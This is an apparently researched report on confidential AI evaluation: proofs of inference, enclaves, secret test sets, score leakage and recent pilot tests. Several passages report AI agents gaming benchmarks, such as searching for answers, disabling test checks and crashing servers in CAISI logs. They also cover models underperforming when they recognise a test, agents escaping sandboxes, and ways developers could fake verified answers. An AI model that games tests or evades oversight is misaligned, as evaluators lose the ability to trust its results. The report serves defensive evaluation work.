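Using 60 proofs instead of 1,000 would cut Sable's time on the running example from 4–7 hours to 15–25 minutes. The evaluator would often miss a developer that added one or two points to its score, but a difference that small is within the test's three-point margin of error.

Sampling works badly when a few answers decide the result. A government might want to know whether a model can complete even one of 1,000 dangerous tasks. If the model completed exactly one, the developer could hide this by faking a single answer. Checking 60 answers at random would catch the fake only 6% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would take 950 checks.

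The sample has to stay secret until the developer has committed to its answers. Otherwise, the developer could cheat on only the answers that nobody will check. Sampling does not protect the questions, because the developer has to see all of them to answer. Sampling reduces the work that commit-then-reveal requires but does not replace it.

### Checking part of each computation

The evaluator can also check a random sample of the computation behind a single answer. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides the model's computation into chunks, roughly two for each layer. The prover commits to the values at every boundary between chunks, then proves a few randomly chosen chunks, plus the first and last, which connect the computation to the question and the answer. With TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, proving 7 of the 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all of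 them.

Lim and Yong also ran the method once on Llama-2-70B, which is the same size as the model in the running example. They divided the computation into 163 chunks and proved the first, the last and three chosen at random from the 161 in between. The proof took 1,259 seconds on a server with two terabytes of memory and no GPU, and checking it took 46 seconds. But if only one of those 161 chunks is false, an audit has a 3 in 161 chance, or 1.9%, of picking it. If the same cheat were repeated in every answer, it would take 160 separate audits to have a 95% chance of catching it.

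For a test, proving a few answers completely is better than lightly auditing all of them. Suppose the developer faked 50 of 1,000 answers, with one false chunk in each. Lightly auditing all 1,000 answers would take 5,000 chunk proofs and catch at least one fake about 61% of the time. The same 5,000 proofs would fully cover 30 answers and catch at least one fake about 79% of the time. Much of the difference comes from the first and last chunks, which take up two of every five proofs in a light audit. Light audits make more sense for a commercial service that answers millions of questions and can't practically prove any answer in full.

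A prover that derives the random choice from its own commitments can also retry until the sample misses the false chunk. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. An evaluator can prevent this by accepting one commitment per question and only then sending its own random number. Lim and Yong don't claim that their proofs hide the weights, so a developer with a secret model would need additional protection.

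*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces full proofs with random checks. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights and, for each question, a commitment to every intermediate value in the model's computation. The evaluator picks an output value at random and asks the developer to reveal it, along with the values and weights used to calculate it. The evaluator redoes the calculation, then picks one of those earlier values at random and repeats the process back to the question. Checking a single random point would be too weak, because similar models often differ noticeably only in their later layers.

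| Llama-2-7B on the same computer | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchuri and colleagues | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | About 3.4 MB | 12 milliseconds |
| zkLLM, a full proof | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |

The lightweight check is good at catching a developer that ran a different model. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base model it was trained from. The two have similar weights, but their intermediate values differed measurably in every comparison. The researchers also tried to forge intermediate values that would make a false answer look genuine, and none of about 3.5 million random paths through the forgeries came close to passing.

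A more careful cheater could change only one value in a layer. Llama-2-7B's layers are 4,096 values wide, so a random path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of including that change, and the evaluator would need more than 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding it. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem.

The check also reveals some of the model's weights. Checking one path through Llama-2-7B reveals up to about 786,000 of them, so a test with one path for each of 1,000 questions could reveal as much as 11% of the model. Anchuri and colleagues discuss adding zero-knowledge proofs to hide the revealed values. Until someone adds them, the method suits open models better than secret ones.

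### Running the test again

The evaluator could also have another party with the weights rerun a sample of the questions and compare the results. This needs no cryptographic proof and adds little compute to the original run. An outside auditor whom the developer trusts with the model could do the rerun, or it could happen in an enclave.

Because of rounding, the two machines' results will rarely match exactly. If the second machine wrote its own answer, one different token could change the rest of the text. It should instead read the original answer and calculate how likely the model was to write each token given the ones before it. The checker then accepts small differences between the two machines' probabilities and rejects large ones.

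Choosing the limit is the hard part. Anchuri and colleagues tested forged values for a tiny network that classifies irises, and every forgery failed when the limit on the average difference in each layer was 0.001, but all of them passed when it was 0.308. For the two versions of Llama-2-7B, the smallest average difference in any part of the model was about 0.013, so a useful limit would have to be lower than that but higher than ordinary rounding error.

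A loose limit could also let a developer switch to a compressed model unnoticed. Lim and Yong's whole-number version of TinyLlama had the same most likely token as the original at about 85% of positions, so a limit that allowed this much disagreement would miss the switch. It is safer to fix the exact model version, software and type of chip before the test, and to allow only the differences that appear between honest repeats of the same run on different machines.

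Anchuri and colleagues also describe a method for resolving a disagreement between two servers, which works if at least one of them is honest. Each server commits to all its intermediate values. A referee asks both for a value halfway through the computation, and their answers show whether they had already diverged by then. The referee keeps halving the range until it finds the first step where they differ, and repeats only that step. For a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds. Two honest servers must round their results identically, or the search will end at a harmless rounding difference. In a secret test, both servers would need the weights and the questions, so the developer would have to trust a second host with its model.

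## What a secure score can leak and what it cannot show

Enclaves, encryption and proofs protect the questions and the model weights while a test runs. Even if every cryptographic guarantee holds, the result that the parties choose to release afterwards can reveal part of a secret, and people can draw wrong conclusions from it.

### How repeated scores reveal a hidden test

One score on the running example gives the developer less than 10 bits of information about the test, which is too little to train on. But the answer key to 1,000 yes-or-no questions contains only 1,000 bits, and 100 scores can reveal almost that many.

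*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to exploit such scores. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. On average, the kept sets agree with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 1,000 random submissions would raise the final score to about 71% without any knowledge of the subject.

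A developer in a secret test can do this without seeing the questions. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) built variants that send each prompt to one of two existing language models according to a random rule. The rule works on any prompt, so a developer could put it in inference code that the evaluator cannot read.

Testing many versions and reporting only the best also inflates a score, even if the developer never uses the feedback to change a model. In a simulation of Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues found that testing ten variants added about 100 points to the highest rating. Evaluators can limit this by having the enclave publish every result in a public log, as in the *Attestable Audits* protocol, so that a developer can't leave out low scores.

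Deliberate attacks are the worst case, and ordinary research seems to do much less damage. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, point out that heavily reused benchmarks have mostly stayed informative. They gave AI research agents, all running Claude Opus, a validation set to query while training models on eight datasets. The agents overfitted when they also had access to the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than on fresh data. Automated research may make overfitting more common. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) cites several studies in which self-improving systems that kept querying a fixed benchmark often promoted versions that were no better.

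### Releasing less feedback

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only when it beats the previous best by more than a set step, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that step. Suppose the step is two points and the best score so far is 70%. If the next version scores 71%, the developer still sees 70%. If it scores 72.4%, the developer sees 72%. With two-point steps, the displayed score can rise at most 50 times, however many versions the developer submits, so the feedback contains little information.

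Blum and Hardt tried their attack on 4,000 hidden labels. Scores became badly inflated on an ordinary leaderboard that showed five decimal places, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a data-science site, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. For 1,000 questions and 100 submissions, their formula allows an error of more than 30 points at 95% confidence, whatever the step size.

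Bertran and colleagues get a more useful guarantee by cutting the feedback to one bit, which tells the developer only whether the new version beat the previous best. The evaluator also limits the number of submissions, T, and the number of improvements. The j-th improvement can occur after at most

N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

different histories of feedback, where C counts the ways to choose j − 1 items from T − 1. The error at that point is then at most

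ε_j = √(ln(2N_j/δ_j) / 2n)

where n is the number of questions and δ_j is the allowed chance of failure. With 5,000 questions, 50 submissions and seven improvements, the error is at most 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With the running example's 1,000 questions, the limits are 5.3 and 10.5 points. Honest developers may lose little from such sparse feedback, because the Claude agents did as well with one bit as with full scores, or better. Those agents trained fairly small models, however, and a frontier developer might need more detail to find out why its model failed.

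*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the reusable holdout, which compares results on hidden data with results on data the analyst already has. An evaluator could apply this method to a secret test.

1. The evaluator publishes practice questions from the same source as the hidden ones. It sets a threshold, such as four points, and a budget.
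2. The developer submits a model, and the evaluator's program compares its scores on the two sets. The program adds a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, the developer gets back only its practice score, which it could have worked out itself.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, the developer gets the hidden score with some noise added, and the budget falls by one.
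5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, all with random labels, so no method could truly do better than 50%. An analyst who used the hidden data to choose 500 variables that looked useful got a reported accuracy of over 63% on that data. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy. When the researchers made 20 variables informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier with it. They used less noise and a lower threshold than their proof requires, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the experiment.

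The method works less well for language models. If a developer trained a model on the practice questions, it would score far higher on them than on the hidden set, and every submission would use up some of the budget. The evaluator would detect the overfitting but would soon need new questions.

Both remedies also assume that the evaluator knows who is submitting. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping a single ladder for the whole test instead of one per developer.

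Detailed results are harder to protect. A safety evaluator might report separate scores for cyberattacks, weapons and self-harm, and a model can set a record on some weighting of these scores without improving overall. Allouah and Duchi tested their attack on four public language-model benchmarks with five to ten categories each, using up to 32,768 submissions. They counted a false winner when the attacker's final model ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones.

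| Feedback to the attacker | False winners, average of four benchmarks | False winners on HELM Capabilities | The same, counting only gains above half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| New records in the overall score | 48.5% | 56.0% | 8.4% |
| Category scores, unless an earlier version was at least as good in every category | 95.2% | 93.2% | 66.8% |

No evaluator would run a confidential test 32,768 times, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development causes this problem. If each developer gets only a few runs, the evaluator could reasonably publish category scores. If it allows many runs, it should release one overall score and withhold the category scores until it retires the questions.

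### What the answers carry out

If the evaluator receives the model's answers as well as the score, much more information leaves the enclave. A model that picks each token from a vocabulary of about 65,000 conveys at most two bytes per token, so one million tokens can carry about 2 megabytes. A model with 32 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes, so an evaluator would need at least 8,000 tests of one million tokens each to receive all the weights. The model's outputs would also have to encode the weights instead of answering the test questions.

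But the size of a leak is a poor measure of its value. Bertran and colleagues compressed the training recipe that one agent had found into a 32-token prompt. A new agent with only that prompt, the training data and some starter code could largely reproduce the first agent's results, because it already knew the techniques the prompt named.

A competitor can train its own model to imitate a better one without having the better model's weights. It trains on the better model's answers, which show how to lay out a solution, which steps to take and when to refuse. One million tokens would not reproduce a whole frontier model, but worked solutions to 1,000 expert questions in a subject could teach a weaker model something about it. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not prevent people from extracting a model by prompting it.

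Testing a model already on sale adds little to this risk, because any customer can collect its answers. Testing adds more if the model is unreleased or runs without its usual filters. The developer can limit the length of answers, withhold the model's reasoning, or release only the score, though releasing only the score hides marking errors.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A signed score applies only to the configuration that ran in the enclave. The service users get may add a system prompt (instructions the developer places before each conversation), filters or tools, and may use different sampling settings. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to report the model version and any settings that could change the result, including temperature and system prompts.

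Whether a test should include the developer's filters depends on its purpose. A test for dangerous abilities should leave them out, because someone who steals the weights will not run them. A test of whether a product is safe for the public should include them, even though any filter that is itself a model needs extra memory and adds more secret code to the enclave.

The parties can extend Schnabl and colleagues' design by hashing the weights, inference code, system prompt, filters and settings together, and serving users from an enclave that checks this hash. But changing one word of the system prompt would produce a new hash, and the old score would no longer apply. Rerunning the test after every small change would gradually make the questions less useful. The parties could instead keep the weights and code fixed, publicly log every other change and agree on which changes require a new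 test.

Few services offer users such a check. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the parties shut the enclave down after the test, and nothing ties the score to the model that the public reaches through Google's ordinary services. An outsider could get weaker evidence by running public questions inside the enclave and later sending them to the public service. Very different answers would suggest a different model, but similar answers would be weaker evidence that the model is the same, because a developer could recognise the public questions and send them to the tested version.

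### Whether the hidden questions are any good

Isaac and colleagues compare a contaminated benchmark to an exam whose questions a student has already seen. Keeping the questions secret does not make them better. When OpenAI audited 138 public software tasks, it found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which it could do only because it could read the tasks. Outsiders can't read a secret test, so its faults may go unnoticed for years. Secret questions may also favour one language or region. Correct answers can also change over time, as in ISED's example of asking a model who the current prime minister of Canada is.

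An independent reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement can read the questions, or a random sample of them. Evaluators can also describe how they made and validated the dataset, and publish metadata and possibly some invented examples, without exposing the test. ISED recommends this, and asks them to disclose their relationship with the developer and the uncertainty in each score. For example, a score of 83 correct out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%.

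Releasing retired questions lets anyone look for errors, though only after people have relied on the scores. The evaluator should commit to the whole test in advance with a Merkle tree, so that it can later reveal some questions and prove they were in the original test. It should also commit to the answer key, the marking rule and the pass mark. Without these commitments, an evaluator could drop awkward questions or move the pass mark after seeing a result.

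Deciding how much of a test set to release is difficult because developers can use old questions to generate similar training data. ISED therefore thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce contamination substantially. They can then use the withheld questions as a control and check whether models score differently on the released ones, as ARC Prize does.

No commitment or enclave can show that the questions were secret before the test. An employee may have pasted them into a chatbot, or a contractor may have sold similar ones to a developer. The Gemini tests reduced this risk by using prompts that no model had ever processed. Data providers wrote those prompts under non-disclosure terms, so the prompts' secrecy before the test still depended on the providers keeping to those terms.

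A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Encryption hides the questions from the developer's staff, but the model has to read them, and a list of multiple-choice questions doesn't look like ordinary use. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. An evaluator can write questions that resemble real requests, or ask each question in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that does not. A large difference between the two scores would suggest that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but a small difference could mean that it recognised both versions.

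### Who marks the answers

A secret test can use three kinds of marker, and each reveals different information.

| Marker | What has to leave the enclave | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A program with fixed answers | The number correct | Works only for questions with short, definite answers |
| A second model inside the enclave | The number correct, plus a sample for people to check | Can make the same mistake many times |
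| People | Every answer, in readable form | The graders see the answers and may know whose model wrote them |

Grading against fixed answers reveals the least. It suits multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, but not tests of whether a model gives useful instructions for an attack. A program can also compare a summary with a reference text, and a small classifier can detect toxic language. Both can run inside the enclave.

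A second language model can also judge longer answers inside the enclave. If the judge is another company's secret model, that company has to trust the enclave as well. If the judge is public, the developer can study it and train its model to write answers that the judge scores highly. Errors that all go in one direction are a particular concern. ISED gives the example of an automated judge that miscounts refusals and so skews the whole result, and recommends that people check some of its decisions. If people checked 100 of the 1,000 answers and found the judge wrong on five, its true error rate would probably be between about 2% and 11%, but the check would reveal a tenth of the answers to them.

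Human graders handle unusual answers best, but they need to see the question and the answer in plain text. In the Gemini test with the nonprofit AVERI, AVERI's staff decrypted the outputs and judged them. They knew which model they were testing, whereas the people who assess results in a "double-blind" medical trial usually don't know who received the treatment. An evaluator could hide the model's identity by mixing in answers from other models, although a distinctive writing style might still reveal it.

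### Agents that need tools

Isaac and colleagues say that secrecy matters most for sensitive tests, such as those in cybersecurity. In many of these tests the model works as an agent, running programs over many steps in a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment). Trask and colleagues suggest that attestation could catch a model tampering with its own test. This would need software that keeps measuring after loading, and it works differently for the weights, the sandbox and the harness (the software that runs the test).

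The weights should never change during a test, so the enclave can check them by reading and hashing them again. At an assumed two gigabytes per second, this would take 70 seconds for the 140-gigabyte model in the running example. The harness should not change either, but a model that has broken out of its sandbox may be able to alter the checking software too, so that software should run in a separate virtual machine. A fixed hash would not work for the sandbox, because even an honest agent has to change it by writing files, installing packages and running programs, and would fail the check as soon as it did.

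Most known cheating would also leave the weights and harness unchanged. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used an AI tool to search the centre's old test logs for agents that had succeeded by cheating. The shares of cheating they found are lower bounds.

| Test | How the agent cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | Searched the internet for answers | 0.3% |
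| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on known software flaws | Crashed the server instead of using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Rehashing might catch only the disabled checks, and only if the enclave kept hashes of the test files. CAISI describes simpler defences, such as restoring the original test files before scoring and adding checks that the agent can't see. It also recommends having several AI reviewers that know the intended solution read the transcripts, which are full records of what the agent did. People then check the cases the reviewers flag. In a secret test, the AI reviewers could run inside the enclave and release only a count of suspected cheats. For people to check the flagged cases, those transcripts would have to leave the enclave, and an agent's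 transcript can be much longer than a single answer.

Internet access is a bigger threat to secrecy. An agent that types part of a question into a search engine sends that part to an outside company. Even a request for an unusual software package can hint at the task. An open connection also removes the limits on how much data can leave the enclave, so hidden code could send out the model weights or the whole question set.

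CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, but lets agents in its cybersecurity tests install packages and visit a short list of approved sites. For a secret test, the parties could go further and copy the packages, documentation and target servers into the enclave beforehand, so that the agent needs no outside connection. This works well for a hacking puzzle with a known target, but less well for a task that depends on live websites. CAISI notes that for some tasks, full internet access is necessary or gives the most realistic measure of what a model can do. An evaluator who cuts the connection for such a task may underestimate a dangerous ability.

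## Pilots with government and independent evaluators

Few organisations have tried to run one party's secret test on another party's secret model. OpenMined, the nonprofit that develops PySyft, took part in most of the attempts. In 2023 the British government's new Frontier AI Taskforce chose OpenMined as one of 11 technical partners. The AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), took over the taskforce's work that November.

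### The 2024 rehearsal

In the first trial of an enclave, GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for AISI's secret tests. According to Trask and colleagues (2024), the trial was meant to test whether two organisations could agree on a computation that neither could fully inspect.

AISI and Anthropic each set up a small cluster of ordinary servers and installed a Datasite, a PySyft server that holds private data and controls who may use it. The enclave ran on Microsoft Azure, with an AMD processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services checked its attestation reports. Staff had to change firewall rules and approve each connection on both sides so that the three systems could communicate.

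Once staff at both organisations had approved a researcher's test code, the Datasites sent the real model and the five rows to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the test, gave the result only to the researcher who had started it, and shut down. Both organisations could read a log of every step.

The participants did this on one call, which took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time writing, reading and approving the code.

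These times cover only the call. Trask and colleagues also planned to measure how long each organisation took to gather internal approvals, but they report no figure for that or for setting up the servers and firewalls. They report no score either, though GPT-2's result on five rows would have meant little. The participants complained that the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

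Bucknall and colleagues point out two limits of the trial: it covered only a benchmark, and it showed the evaluator the model's architecture. OpenMined now accepts a more basic criticism, writing in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial gave useful feedback but missed the main goal because neither organisation had trusted the enclave with a real secret.

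OpenMined also tried PySyft without an enclave, on training data instead of a model. EleutherAI's *third party evals* describes how the nonprofit research group hosted a private collection of over 200,000 documents, some of which came from a non-public AISI dataset rich in information about three fairly harmless biological agents. An outside evaluator wrote a keyword search using mock documents, and EleutherAI read the code, ran it on the real documents and released a summary.

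The search for the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of the documents it returned were relevant. The search for RSV, a respiratory virus, found 60% of the relevant documents, but only 11% of those it returned were relevant. The evaluator could not have known this from the summary alone, so EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure how well their method works before they run it on data they can't see. The trial also didn't prove to the evaluator that EleutherAI had run the search as written or on the promised data, but an enclave could.

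### The 2026 tests of a Gemini model

On 27 August 2026 Google announced two tests that did use real secrets. Both evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google does not publish. The evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, in the first test and Singapore's AI Safety Institute in the second.

AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that tests whether a model helps with harmful requests and is run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute wrote its own prompts to draw out content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

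The 2026 technical report by Trask and colleagues describes AVERI's test, which ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel TDX processor and one H100.

1. One party launched the enclave.
2. Each party asked the enclave for a signed report on its software.
3. Google streamed the weights into the enclave, and AVERI encrypted its prompts and sent them in.
4. Each party approved the code that would run, although AVERI could not inspect all of Google's.
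5. The model answered the prompts, and the enclave returned the answers in encrypted form.
6. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them.

AVERI had the same kind of access as an ordinary customer, who sends prompts and reads answers. The enclave hid the prompts from Google but gave AVERI no further access to the model.

The achievement was partly institutional, because Google's lawyers and security staff agreed to load proprietary weights into a machine that also ran an outside group's software. But Google chose a cautious case. Flash-Lite is a small model that Google had already been selling for about a year, although Google and OpenMined call it "frontier-class".

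OpenMined also claims that every earlier AI evaluation made one side take the risk of exposure. This is true only of closed models.

### What the Gemini report leaves out

In their announcement, Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the findings, but the report contains none about the model. It leaves out how many prompts AVERI used, how many harmful answers the model gave, how long the test took and what it cost. It also leaves out whether Google's usual safety filters were running, which would affect the meaning of any score. It gives the benchmark version as AIRR 1.0 in one place and AIRR 1.4 in another. The only overhead figure it gives is NVIDIA's, with none measured in the tests. It includes little about Singapore's test beyond a description of the prompts.

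Readers therefore can't learn from the report how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is or check the enclave's claimed speed. The evaluators may have had good reasons to withhold the score, but publishing the number of prompts and the running time would have revealed almost nothing, and other evaluators need those figures to plan a test.

The report is more open about its security gaps, which add up because they all involve the same company.

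| Role | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 Gemini tests |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the model | Anthropic, with GPT-2 as a stand-in | Google |
| Cloud operator | Microsoft | Google |
| Checker of the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Maker of the processor | AMD | Intel |
| Maker of the GPU | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Code that ran the model | Visible to both sides | Partly hidden |

In the rehearsal, which involved nothing that needed protecting, the model's owner was separate from the cloud operator and the attestation service. In the real tests, Google filled all three roles and kept part of its inference code hidden. Trask and colleagues say that AVERI knew this and accepted it, but they don't say whether Singapore's institute did.

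The hidden code matters even if Google did not intend to cheat, because software that serves a model to customers often logs requests for debugging and billing. In an enclave, these logs disappear at shutdown unless the code sends them elsewhere, and nobody outside Google could check whether it did. The model server exchanged messages with other software through a channel inside the machine instead of over a network, which made an accidental leak less likely. But the report does not mention any barrier that would have stopped the hidden code from opening its own network connection.

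The tests therefore gave AVERI good protection against accidental logging but much weaker protection against a developer determined to read the prompts. Google's claim that it "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is accurate if Google's own code and attestation service behaved as it said.

The people who wrote the report also ran the tests. Fifteen of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the rest come from AVERI, MLCommons, OpenMined and Singapore's institute. Andrew Trask, the lead author, belongs to both Google and OpenMined, and OpenMined lists Google among its early funders. PySyft is open source, so outsiders can look for flaws in it, but no independent party has published an assessment of the tests.

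MLCommons also has to decide whether its prompts are still secret after a model has processed them inside an enclave that was supposed to delete them. If it trusts the enclave, it can reuse the prompts on the next model, which is the main practical benefit of the method. Otherwise it has to replace them, as it would have without the enclave.

### A larger model, and a look inside it

In June 2026 the Brussels think tank Pour Demain worked with Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave hosting, to run a far bigger model in an enclave. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) gives Tinfoil's account. The model was GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model with about 744 billion weights, and it ran on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Those GPUs have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, so the model must have used less than the usual two bytes per weight.

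Pour Demain wanted to examine the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, because some failures show up there but not in its answers. It used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from AISI that copies the activations as each layer runs. It also demonstrated controls on which data an auditor may export.

vllm-lens makes an enclave much slower. Producing one token takes hundreds of GPU operations, and the processor normally records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. A replay doesn't run the code that copies out activations, so vllm-lens has to turn the recording off. The processor then sends every instruction separately, and each one crosses the encrypted link to the GPU. McCann-Sayles and Verma give these timings, apparently for a smaller model, alongside some percentages for GLM-5.1.

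| Setting | Enclave off | Enclave on | Slowdown | Slowdown with GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on, no inspection | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Recording off, no inspection | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Recording off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The 33% to 38% slowdown is for an inspected model in an enclave compared with an inspected model outside one. Most of the total slowdown comes from turning off the recording, which made the model about 3.5 times slower before any encryption. With both the inspection and the enclave, the model took 4.9 times as long as in a normal run, so a one-hour test would take nearly five hours. That is acceptable for an audit, and the authors think the tool could leave the recording on for every layer the auditor is not examining.

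The 6.7% figure is the more useful one for ordinary benchmarks. It suggests that an enclave can run a model of nearly frontier size without a large loss of speed, which tests on a single GPU could not show. But it comes from a vendor, which attributes the slowdown to the link between processor and GPU and does not say how it protected the traffic among the eight GPUs. Anyone can download GLM-5.1, so the trial tested the technology for a confidential audit without the negotiation that a closed model's developer would require.

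### Medical tests and a US agreement

Hospitals face a similar conflict, because privacy law and ethics keep them from sharing patient data and companies want to protect their diagnostic models. MLCommons runs MedPerf, a platform that usually uses federated evaluation, in which each hospital runs the model on its own patients' data and shares only the results. This protects the data but gives each hospital a copy of the model.

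Trask and colleagues report that in 2026 MedPerf also tested encrypted medical-imaging models inside Google's Confidential Space, the system that later hosted the Gemini tests. Google's claim to be first therefore depends on the words "proprietary" and "frontier". The medical work is a closer precedent than the 2024 rehearsal in one respect, because hospitals must protect their data under strict rules even when no trial is under way.

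The US government has agreed to work on confidential evaluation but has not published a trial. NIST's *Announcement* (2026), dated 27 March, says that CAISI, which is part of NIST, will work with OpenMined on tests in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay secret. The research will use PySyft and inform voluntary standards. The announcement's examples concern the effect of AI on workers and productivity, where the sensitive material would be records from real workplaces. The agreement may also help evaluators who have secret tests of weapons knowledge, but NIST does not mention such tests.

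### How government evaluators get access now

Government evaluators mostly need the developer's consent to test a model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but notes that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model.

Three events in autumn 2026 showed how fragile that access is. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. It had dropped the request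 by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

An enclave would not have changed any of these decisions, because they were about whether and when a British agency should test American models. AISI can also test a model through the developer's interface without holding its weights.

American testing is voluntary as well. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a framework in early August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies. The White House has not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it gives evaluators any way to keep their test questions secret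 from the companies they test.

The US evaluator's independence is also in doubt. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), it belongs to the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials have recently had to answer informally to a White House office. An enclave controls only who first receives a test's results, so a developer may worry about where they go afterward.

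Some outside evaluators, including AISI, have had access to a model for less than a week, and others for more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, which they match to the European Union's Code of Practice.

- At the first level, evaluators can query the model and get minimal information about it. This might suit a minor update.
- At the second, they also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of the next token, and get substantial information about how the developer built and tested the model.
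- At the third, they have full access to the activations and can train the model further. This might suit a model with a large jump in abilities, or cases where privacy technology makes such access safe.

On this scale, the Gemini tests were at the first level and Pour Demain's trial was near the third. In the Gemini tests, AVERI used an enclave to hide its questions, while Pour Demain showed how one could let an auditor see more of a model without taking a copy. Developers may care more about the second use because it removes a reason to refuse deep access, whereas the first mainly benefits the evaluator.

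Some evaluators are asking for a different kind of access, in which they work inside AI companies. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories welcome frontier companies' calls for this arrangement. They want embedded evaluators to have full editorial control, receive no payment that depends on their findings, and not be owned by, or do major business with, the companies they assess. They also want each company to host several evaluator organisations, so that disagreements become visible.

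Embedded evaluators could examine training, staff practices and past incidents, none of which a benchmark can test. But they would work on the company's premises and probably on its computers, so embedding them would not hide a test set from the company. They could still use an enclave for their secret questions, and would be well placed to check that the model in the enclave is the one the company sells.

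### Whether promises are enough

Bucknall and colleagues argue that outside evaluation cannot be effective unless both sides can protect their secrets, and that current practice neglects the evaluator's. They note that most proposals for safer access aim to stop evaluators from leaking the model. Several of these proposals let the developer see the whole audit.

Their argument applies to the scoring method as well as the questions, because a developer who knows only how an evaluator will score a model can still improve the score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Some of the company's cars contained software that detected official tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the running time and the air pressure, and then changed how the emission controls worked. Volkswagen could write that software because it knew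 the test procedure in detail. An AI developer would not need to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is happening and runs the model itself.

They also think evaluators are badly placed to negotiate better terms, because the arrangements are voluntary and a developer who dislikes an evaluator's conditions can walk away without penalty. Bucknall and colleagues add that a badly written law could force developers to grant access that puts their model weights at risk.

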